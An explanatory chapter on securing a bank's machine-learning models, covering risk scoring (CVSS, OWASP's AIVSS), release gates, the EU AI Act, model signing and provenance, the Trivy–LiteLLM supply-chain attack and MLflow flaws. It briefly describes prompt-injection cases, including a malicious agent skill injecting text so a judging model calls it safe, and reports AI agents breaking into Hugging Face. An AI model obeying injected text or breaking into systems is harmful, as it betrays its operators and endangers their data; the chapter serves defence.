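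The formula is only a starting point. Attackers repeat what works, so a higher success rate will probably attract more attacks. Losing £10,000 every day also gives the same average as losing £3.65 million once a year, but a small bank might survive only the daily losses.

### How severity scores work

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate the severity of software flaws. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions about the flaw. Some are about how hard it is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs a login or a user's help. Others are about how badly an attack would affect the secrecy, correctness and availability of the system's data and services, and those of other systems connected to it. A published method converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or more is Critical.

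CVSS scores reflect expert judgement. When NIST (2022) evaluated the version 3 equation, it examined how well the scores captured the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. Even a perfect match with those opinions would not show that a flaw scoring 8 does twice as much damage as one scoring 4.

These questions suit a flaw in a software library, which behaves much the same way wherever the library runs, but they fit a learned weakness badly. If the assistant reveals balances to people who invent an emergency, the analyst has to rate the attack's complexity as either low or high, even though the trick might work once in five attempts or once in 5,000, depending on the wording and the assistant's instructions.

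OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. Version 0.8 starts from a CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make an attack worse. Assessors rate each of ten features as 0, 0.5 or 1. These include how freely the agent acts, which tools it can use and how long it keeps information in memory.

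In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is Low, and the ten ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is

(10 − 2.1) × 6.5/10 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98.

The multiplier is 0.97 because someone has demonstrated the attack. It would be 1 if attackers were already using the attack and 0.5 if the attack were only theoretical. Adding the uplift to 2.1 gives 7.1, which is High. The assessors then multiply by 1 for weak or missing mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones. This example uses 1, so the score stays at 7.1.

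When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP sensibly recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act, because patching the original flaw would achieve little.

The AIVSS score itself is less convincing. OWASP calls agents' behaviour probabilistic, but the formula has no term for how often an attack succeeds. The formula also pushes most results towards the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples as Critical, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and the other three as High.

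Small judgements can change the severity band. In the example above, the assessors gave the assistant the full 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goals. OWASP defines a 1 as being for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets 0.5. With a 0.5, the assistant's score would be 6.7, which is Medium.

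The rating for mitigations matters even more. If an assessor rates them as strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, so even a weakness that would score 10 drops to 6.7, which is Medium. In another example, where an attacker makes an agent infect a company's internal systems, strong mitigations would lower the score from 9.9 to 6.6. That is well below the CVSS score of 9.4 that OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor". OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. The default multiplier is 1, so mitigations don't lower the score if the team has no evidence for them.

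### Two sets of scores with the same mean

Suppose a platform rates the assistant's risk from malicious files, prompt injection and drift, each from 0 to 10. One version scores 2, 8 and 2, and another scores 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, so a dashboard that shows only the average makes them look equally safe. The bank should hold back the first version until it has dealt with prompt injection. The second has no urgent problem, so the bank could reasonably release it and keep improving it.

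Prompt injection could be given more weight, but whoever sets the weight then decides which version looks safer, perhaps without realising it. If the weight is *w* and the other two risks share the rest, the first version scores 2 + 6*w* and the second still scores 4. The first looks riskier if *w* is above one third and safer if *w* is below it.

Averaging scores also only makes sense if the gaps between them are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, the numbers only show order, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The bank could relabel the 8 as a 5 without changing the order, and the first version's mean would drop to 3. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores for this reason, although the AIVSS formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings.

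Using the highest score instead of the mean avoids the relabelling problem and makes sense if an attacker can choose to attack the weakest point. It is too pessimistic if the attacker has to get through several defences in a row, because one strong defence may be enough to stop the attack.

Neither method shows how strong the evidence behind a score is. A low score for prompt injection might come from 20 test prompts or from 20,000. If no failures occur in 20 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 20,000 prompts, that upper limit falls to 0.015%. The bank should show a range next to each score and mark anything untested as unknown, not as zero.

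*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) uses a weighted sum to rate a company's security. It scores how well the company has implemented each security measure, then weights the scores by how much the measures help each asset and by the asset's value. In a worked example with four assets and three measures, a company that fully implements only the measure resembling robust model training scores 0.37 out of 1 for preventive confidentiality, although its most valuable asset has no preventive confidentiality protection. Breier and colleagues let companies set minimum scores for individual assets, which would reveal this gap. They also recommend varying each input to see how much the total changes.

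A single score still has advantages. A bank with hundreds of models can't hold a meeting about every finding, and without a common scale, the most worried or most persuasive engineer may decide what gets fixed first. A formula gives the same score for the same inputs, even when a manager is impatient to launch. Calculating the score also requires the team to record its assumptions. Anyone who disagrees with the self-modification rating in OWASP's example can find it and work out how it affects the score, which they couldn't do with an engineer's unrecorded opinion that a model is "probably fine."

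To get these advantages, the bank only has to use the score for sorting and keep the inputs with it. For the decision itself, OWASP is also developing decision trees, in which assessors answer a series of questions to arrive at an action.

### How a release gate works

A release gate compares a model's test results with set thresholds, and those results must come from the exact version submitted for release. Verta, which sells a platform for managing models, lets customers block a release until a vulnerability scan has run, block it if the scan finds too many flaws, or leave the decision to their staff. Verta says that some companies require zero vulnerabilities, but a model can meet this rule and still have flaws that the scanner missed.

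A gate can have a separate limit for each risk. If the bank blocks any version with a component score above 6, it blocks the assistant that scored 2, 8 and 2 because of the 8 for prompt injection, even though the other two scores are low.

#### Choosing the threshold

A threshold should reflect the loss the bank is willing to accept. Suppose the bank will tolerate an average loss of £500 a day from the assistant that can make transfers. With 100 attacks a day and £5,000 lost per success, the highest acceptable success rate is

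500 / (100 × 5,000) = 0.1%.

By the rule of three, the assistant would have to withstand 3,000 representative attacks without a failure to demonstrate this with 95% confidence.

This gate would also block many good models. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.03%, less than a third of the limit, has a 59% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 attacks. If the bank ran 10,000 attacks instead, it could allow up to four failures with the same confidence, and it would block this assistant only 18% of the time. The bank therefore has to weigh the cost of more testing against delays to good models.

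Zhang and colleagues based the release threshold in their SecMLOps framework on what their own model could achieve. They tested the framework on a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. Before release, a model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under two kinds of attack. Without an attack, the undefended model had a miss rate of 9.9%, averaged over several false alarm levels. If "performance" means the share of pedestrians detected, a model with that baseline could miss about 28% of them under attack and still pass. The policy includes no justification for accepting that miss rate on a road.

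The attacks are also fairly weak. The first, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes only one step along the gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. The second, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The policy limits how far DeepFool goes past the point where the model's answer changes, but not the total size of the change.

#### Working towards the gate

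When a release depends on a score, people will try to improve the score, and the system may not get any safer. A team can train the assistant on the test prompts, choose an easier set of attacks, or reclassify the mitigations. In OWASP's example of the infected systems, changing the mitigations from partial to strong lowers the score from 8.2 to 6.6, which is enough to pass a gate that blocks anything rated High.

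Even honest retesting weakens a gate. An assistant that fails on exactly 0.1% of attacks has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-attack test. If the team submits ten versions that are all this weak, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The bank can reduce the problem by recording failed submissions and testing resubmitted models on new attacks. It should also set the thresholds before anyone sees the results. Some exceptions will be necessary, for example when an urgent fix fails an unrelated check. Each exception should have an expiry date and a named person responsible for it.

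### Who decides in the SecMLOps framework

Zhang and colleagues divide the work into four stages. During planning, a business manager sets the goals and identifies the relevant laws, usually with help from outside security experts. During design, a solution architect chooses the model, the data sources and the security measures. Data engineers, data scientists and software engineers then develop the system under an MLOps engineer's supervision. After deployment, the MLOps engineer runs the system, and a dedicated security engineer updates the monitoring.

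For the risk assessment, the security engineer rates the likelihood of each threat, the architect rates its impact on the system, and the MLOps engineer estimates the consequences for operations. The resulting table shows likelihood as a letter and impact as a colour, rather than combining them into a single score.

Every new version of the model needs approval from both the data scientist and the security engineer, so someone other than the model's developer has to agree. In a small team one person may do both jobs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the safeguard.

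The researchers also measured the downsides of some security steps by comparing an undefended pedestrian detector with one that used four defences during training, including adversarial training.

| Condition | Miss rate, undefended | Miss rate, defended |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| About 10% of training labels poisoned | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
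| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defended model is much more robust, but it is not necessarily safer. Let *a* be the share of pictures that someone has altered with FGSM. The defences add 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate on ordinary pictures and remove 20.7 points on altered ones, so they break even when

1.5(1 − *a*) = 20.7*a*, which gives *a* ≈ 6.8%.

For the combined attack in the last row, the figure is about 3.7%. Attackers surely alter a far smaller share of the pictures that a car's camera takes on ordinary streets. If poisoned training data is also unlikely, the defences would cause more missed pedestrians than they prevent. They might still be worth having if an attacker would choose the moments when a miss is most likely to kill someone, but the robustness figures alone aren't enough to determine that.

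The defences also slowed the system down. The average time per picture rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds, and security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor time. In a separate experiment, a detector without defences needed 290 passes through the training data and reached a miss rate of 11.3%. With mild adversarial training, it needed 320 passes and reached 16.35%, and with stronger training it needed 450 and reached 23.65%. The mild setting worsened detection by about five percentage points in this experiment, compared with 1.5 in the main test, which used some different settings. A bank could not rely on either figure for its own model.

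These experiments tested the four training defences, not the eight roles or the double approval. Adversarial training with early stopping, which ends training once results stop improving, sometimes did as well as all four defences together. Nobody has shown that companies using these roles and the double approval release safer models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, but that entry excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. It therefore doesn't cover the bank's fraud classifier, even if fraudsters can easily fool it. The assistant is probably not high-risk either if it only answers questions about accounts, but it could become so if the bank let it assess loan applications. Suppose the bank also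 builds a third model to score loan applicants in the EU.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, must state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, tampered models, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate, so the bank has to justify its own thresholds.

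Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release. The bank would need a written monitoring plan and would have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the model's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A drift alert could be part of this, but the bank would also have to find out how the drift had affected loan decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

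#### Standards and NIST's guidance

Delays in writing the supporting standards were a major reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are turning general requirements such as Article 15 into detailed ones. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers, but only after the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, while the cybersecurity standard was still in preparation. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, does not give the same presumption.

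NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, organises risk management under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and an updated classification of attacks on machine learning in 2025. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. These documents can help the bank decide what to examine, but they don't set a pass mark for models, and NIST does not certify companies against the AI Risk Management Framework.

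#### Why a mapping does not prove compliance

Many security products come with a table matching their features to the clauses of a law or framework. OWASP, for example, describes AIVSS as aligned with NIST's four headings and links to a table matching it to AIUC-1, another AI standard. Such a table can help a bank notice that it has no process for a whole topic. It shows that a feature and a clause cover the same subject, but not that the bank used the feature properly or that the result was good enough.

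Suppose a platform marks Article 15 as complete because the bank has run a robustness test on the loan model. The test may have used input changes that no applicant could make, or an older version of the model. If the platform checks only whether a test took place, the test may even have shown that the model is easy to fool.

The legal responsibility also stays with the bank. The provider of a credit-scoring model normally assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration, without an outside body checking the work first. If a regulator later questions the model, the bank will need the test results for the version it released, the reasons for its thresholds and records of how it responded to problems found in monitoring.

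## Securing the pipeline and the platform itself

The bank's test results and approvals are useful only if nobody could have swapped the model after the test, edited the results or taken over the tool that produced them. Cryptography can rule out some of this tampering. Ruling out the rest depends on what else can get into the pipeline. In March 2026, attackers got into many pipelines through a security scanner.

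### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. If a single weight out of billions changes, the hash is completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and an attacker who tried a trillion files a second would need about 10⁵⁷ years on average.

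The bank can record the hash of the assistant's weights when it tests them and compute it again at deployment. If the two hashes match, the bank is deploying the same weights it tested. For a download, the bank also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, because an attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and the published hash. Even large hosts can be breached. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

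A digital signature removes the need to trust the site. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file *m*, the developer computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)),

where *H* is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed a file with that hash. A valid signature therefore shows who signed these bytes, assuming nobody stole the key, and that they have not changed since. It does not show that the model is safe, since a backdoored model can carry a valid signature too.

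Models usually come as a folder of files, so signing only the weights would leave the other files open to undetected tampering. OpenSSF's Model Signing project hashes every file in the folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If an attacker adds a pickle file next to the signed safetensors files, the folder no longer matches the manifest, even though none of the original files has changed.

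### Public signing logs

Developers lose private keys, or store them in automated pipelines where a thief can copy them. Sigstore avoids most of these problems by using keys that last only minutes. A developer or an automated build logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key for ten minutes. The developer or build signs the file and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks the signature, but the log entry shows that the file was signed while the certificate was valid.

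The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one root hash remains. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 27 for 100 million entries. Altering an old entry would change the root, and outsiders who kept a copy of the root could notice.

Someone who steals a maintainer's account can still get a valid certificate in the maintainer's name. This leaves an entry in a public log, so the maintainer can spot a signature they never made, but only if they monitor the log.

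### Build provenance

Even a genuine signature does not show how the signer made the file. Provenance is a record of the source code, build instructions and build system used to make it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard that record is to forge.

| SLSA build level | Main requirement | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | Honest mistakes are easier to trace, but the record is easy to forge |
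| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs it | Nobody altered the record or the artifact after the build |
| 3 | The service isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | Even someone who controls a build step would struggle to forge the record |

A malicious tool that runs during a Level 3 build can still put malware into the finished package, even though the provenance accurately records how the package was built.

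Provenance is harder to check for models than for ordinary software. A customer can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes. Retraining a language model would be very expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations on graphics chips can produce different weights even if the training is repeated. OpenSSF lists model provenance and reproducibility among the remaining challenges. For the fraud classifier, the bank could at least record hashes of the training data, code and settings. It could then detect a later change to any of them, such as the edited configuration file that gave one data source too much weight.

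### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have fields for models and datasets as well as code libraries. An entry for the assistant might name the original model, its version and hash, its licence, the data the bank used for fine-tuning and the libraries that run it.

Signing the list of components proves who issued it, but a supplier can sign a list that leaves out a dataset. The list is most useful after an incident, when the bank needs to find every system that contains a compromised component. For this, it has to include indirect components, meaning the libraries that other libraries install. It also has to be up to date, which is difficult if each build downloads the newest version of everything.

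A bill of materials also usually covers only what ships in the product, so it omits a scanner that runs only during the build. Companies that wanted to know in March whether their suppliers had run Trivy would generally not have found the answer in a bill of materials.

### Proving where a test result came from

A supplier can sign a statement telling the bank that its loan model is 94% accurate, but the signature doesn't show that the figure is correct. The bank could test the model itself if the supplier handed it over. If the supplier wants to keep the weights secret, two technologies can show that a particular calculation produced the figure.

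The cheaper one is trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) used this in *Laminator*. For an accuracy claim, the hardware hashes the evaluation program, and the program hashes the model and the test set before it calculates the accuracy *a*. The signed statement contains

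(*H*(program), *H*(model), *H*(test set), *a*).

The bank checks the signature against the processor maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Laminator can also attest to how a model was trained, to the make-up of a dataset and to individual answers. Attesting to answers lets a customer check that a supplier is serving the model the customer tested.

The prototype ran on Intel processors, which are too slow for large language models. Newer graphics chips also have protected modes, and a 2024 benchmark by Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. Protected modes are vulnerable to attackers with physical access, however. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract attestation keys from current server processors using equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker has to be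 able to open the machine, and the supplier, which the bank doesn't trust, can do so because it owns the machine.

Cryptographic proofs avoid relying on hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves that a model with those weights gives the stated answers. The bank can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights, but producing the proof is slow. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,800 hostile prompts would take up to 450 hours, or nearly 19 days, even if each answer needed only one run. Faster methods have probably appeared since, and proofs for a small classifier take far less computation.

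Both technologies prove that a calculation took place, but they don't make a flawed evaluation valid. The supplier may have trained the model on the test set, or tested 50 models and reported the best. An attested attack success rate is still wrong if the judge mistakes refusals for successes. So before relying on the proof, the bank has to examine the evaluation program and the test data, or use ones that someone it trusts has examined.

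### How a scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, searches software for known flaws. Many development teams run it automatically through GitHub, the code-hosting site, using a ready-made step called trivy-action. Such steps have version tags, names like 0.34.2 that point to a particular copy of the code. The project's owner can move a tag to different code, and so can anyone who steals the owner's credentials.

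OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, traces the attack to late February 2026. After the first disclosure on 1 March, Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials, but not all at once, so for a few days an attacker with a still-working credential could have used it to steal the replacements.

On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also redirected to malicious code 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action and all seven tags of a related step, setup-trivy. Teams using those tags ran a program that stole credentials, even if they had never changed their settings. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*, which reproduces GitHub's advisory, the malicious scanner was available for about three hours, setup-trivy for four and trivy-action for 12. On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions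 as container images, which were available for about ten hours.

One of the teams that ran Trivy develops LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. A bank might put it between its website and its assistant. In its *Security Update* (2026), the LiteLLM team says it believes the attack on its package began with Trivy. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144*, a record of the malicious package, states this as fact, citing Google's open-source security team. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* adds that LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without requiring a specific version, and that the poisoned code stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public store of Python packages.

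Snyk dates that theft to 24 March, but according to GitHub's advisory, every malicious copy it lists was offline by the early hours of 23 March. The attackers may have stolen the token days earlier and waited to use it.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. LiteLLM's public source code never contained the malware, because the attackers skipped the official build and uploaded directly. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on the computer, even if nothing used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

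A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. Each copy started another Python process, which started another copy, until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who had added a plugin that automatically installed LiteLLM. When developers began discussing the problem on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds to bury the discussion, then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close it.

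#### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, while Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, roughly three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's follow-up, *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff, repeats the 40-minute figure and adds that the team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

Snyk counts about 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day. Spread evenly, that would be about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Many of those downloads were surely of older versions, so far fewer computers received the malware, but the estimate for three hours is still four and a half times as large as the one for 40 minutes. A company checking its own machines should use the longest period, as LiteLLM does when it tells users to investigate anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

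Official records can also be wrong. OSV's entry on the Trivy compromise correctly describes scanner version 0.69.4 as malicious, but its machine-readable list of affected versions omits 0.69.4 and includes years of harmless ones, apparently because the conversion from the original record confused the scanner with trivy-action. A tool that relied on that list alone would fail to flag the malicious version.

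### What would have broken each step

The attackers needed every step to work, so a single control at any of them could have protected a given company.

| Step in the attack | Control that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| The attackers kept access to Trivy after 1 March | Cancel all old credentials at the same moment |
| They moved version tags to malicious code | Refer to outside code by hash, not by tag |
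| Poisoned code read LiteLLM's publishing token | Run the scanner in a job that has no access to the token |
| They uploaded packages from outside LiteLLM's pipeline | Require provenance from the official pipeline |
| Users' computers installed the newest version | Install only versions and hashes chosen in advance |
| The malware sent out the stolen credentials | Let build machines contact only approved addresses |

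Pinning by hash means specifying the exact code to run. OSV recommends it for GitHub steps because a hash, unlike a tag, always refers to the same code. The team also has to pin whatever the step downloads, or an attacker can get in through those downloads.

A team that had recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.6 the week before the attack would have been safe, because Python's hash check would have rejected any other file. Snyk warns that the check would have accepted the malicious packages, since PyPI listed the correct hash for each malicious file, and this is true for a team that collected its hashes during the attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected for much the same reason, because it used fixed versions of its components.

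A provenance check would have caught the malicious packages that passed the hash check, because the attackers had LiteLLM's publishing token but did not build the packages on its build system. Comparing version 1.82.7 with the public source code, as LiteLLM did for its earlier releases after the attack, would also have exposed it immediately. Python's standard installer did not make such checks by default, however, so only users who had set them up themselves would have been protected. LiteLLM has since moved its builds into isolated environments and started signing its container images.

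#### Updating slowly without patching slowly

A pinned component keeps its known flaws until someone updates it, and that can leave little time to update before attacks begin. The developers of Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents, published a detailed advisory about a serious flaw on 17 March 2026. The first attacks came within 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Nobody had published working attack code, so the attackers built their own from the advisory.

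A bank that waits two days before installing any update would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages but left Langflow open to attack. The sensible compromise is to delay routine updates but handle security fixes separately, with an engineer checking that each fix really comes from the project. This takes staff time, and the engineer will sometimes have to decide before the facts are clear.

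### Flaws in MLflow

Attackers who can break into a platform directly don't need to compromise its suppliers. Many teams use MLflow, a free program, to record experiments, compare models and store them in a registry. In 2026, researchers reported flaws in nearly every part of MLflow that affects security.

Attackers are known to have exploited one of these, CVE-2026-64849. MLflow can notify another system of events such as the arrival of a new model, and it has a function for testing the notification address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), MLflow checked the address it was given but not any redirects from it. Someone without a login could therefore make the server fetch information from inside the company's network and return it. In a cloud data centre, this information can include the credentials the cloud provider gives the machine. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

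NVD published the record on 17 August without its own severity score. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that by 20 August attackers were using the flaw to steal credentials. Pentest-Tools's *MLflow Webhook SSRF* (2026) marks the flaw as listed in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

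MLflow can grade a model's answers with scorers from other libraries. Pentest-Tools's *MLflow < 3.17.0* (2026) classes the flaw in this evaluation system, CVE-2026-116692, as remote code execution through the loading of third-party scorers. An attacker who can run code where the grading happens could presumably change the grades. The listing, dated 27 October, links to MLflow's advisory and an NVD entry but has no description of its own, and it does not mark the flaw as exploited. A second scorer flaw, CVE-2026-115886, resembles the notification flaw and can also be exploited without a login, according to Pentest-Tools's entry *MLflow <3.17.0* (2026).

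#### Changing models in the registry

OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes a flaw in how MLflow handles large uploads. MLflow checked whether users were logged in but not whether they had permission to change a particular file, so one user could overwrite another's artifacts. An attacker who stole a junior analyst's password might then be able to replace the bank's fraud classifier. If the bank signs each model before storing it and checks the signature when retrieving it, the replacement will fail the check.

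NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) reports another flaw, in which MLflow put downloaded models in temporary folders that other users of the same machine could write to. An attacker could alter a model after the bank had verified it but before MLflow opened it. MLflow 3.11.0 fixed this, after an earlier fix for the same type of problem proved incomplete. The bank should verify files in a folder that only the loading program can change.

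Opening a model in MLflow could also run an attacker's code, whatever the format of the weights. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026) found that MLflow reads the name of a Python module from a settings file stored with the model and imports it without checking it against a list of trusted modules. MLflow has a switch for blocking pickle files, but it had no effect for one type of statistical model until version 3.15.0, according to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0057* (2026). Keras's safe mode had failed in a similar way.

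MLflow's password protection also had a gap, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*. A company could turn it on and still leave the part of MLflow that runs background jobs open to anyone on the network. This was dangerous only if the company had enabled those jobs.

A long list of flaws partly shows that researchers are looking, and closed products may have just as many that outsiders haven't found. But most of these flaws, including the one criminals used, would have been much harder to exploit on an MLflow server that only the bank's own engineers could reach.

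### Why attackers go after scanners

A scanner needs access to whatever it scans. Trivy ran inside build systems alongside publishing tokens and cloud credentials. On 23 March, the same attackers also compromised a pipeline step for KICS, another security scanner. Snyk notes that all the targeted tools need broad access to do their job. Compromising one popular tool can also reach thousands of companies, because their pipelines run it automatically. The cloud security company Wiz, cited by Help Net Security, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors.

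Scanners can also be attacked through the files they inspect. An attacker may have written any model file, archive or agent skill that a platform opens, and could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Netron, a free viewer that draws a model's layers as a diagram, had such a flaw up to version 9.1.2. HiddenLayer found that a model file with specially written layer names could hide parts of the model from the person inspecting it and, under some conditions, take over the computer.

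Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, has several of these problems. Its documentation warns that it has no login and should not be put on a public network. Anyone who can reach it can start scans and read reports that list the weak points of the company's AI systems. Users also have to give it a key for the language model that judges agent skills, and that key would be useful to an attacker. A malicious skill can also use prompt injection to make the model report it as safe. The scanner marks untrusted text, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

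### Hardening the bank's own pipeline

The bank can limit the damage by planning for an attacker to eventually control one of its tools. For example, it can run the model scanner in a temporary virtual machine that receives a copy of the file, has no network connection and holds no credentials. When the scan ends, the bank keeps the verdict and deletes the machine. A malicious file that takes over this scanner cannot steal credentials or send data out.

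A scanner that relies on an outside language model needs network access, so the bank should let it contact only that service. The judging model should have no tools and return only a verdict. An injected instruction can then cause a wrong verdict but can't make the model read other files or send data anywhere.

Least privilege means giving each job only the access it needs. For the fraud classifier, the bank could divide the work like this:

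| Job | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Payment records, training code | New models |
| Scanning and testing | One model, test data | Test reports |
| Release | Approved models, test reports | Signatures, the live system |

Only the release job can sign models, and it runs no outside tools. If LiteLLM's pipeline had been divided this way, the poisoned scanner could not have read the publishing token. Before signing, the release job should also check that the model's hash matches the one in the test report, which ties the bank's approval to the version it tested. Credentials that expire within minutes also help, because they no longer work if a thief waits days to use them, as LiteLLM's attackers may have done.

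Isolating a hijacked scanner does not stop it from approving bad models. To detect this, the bank can add harmless versions of a few known malicious files to each day's scans and stop all releases if the scanner misses one. A careful attacker could program the scanner to recognise those files, so the bank should also scan its most important models with a second scanner from another supplier, installed and updated separately.
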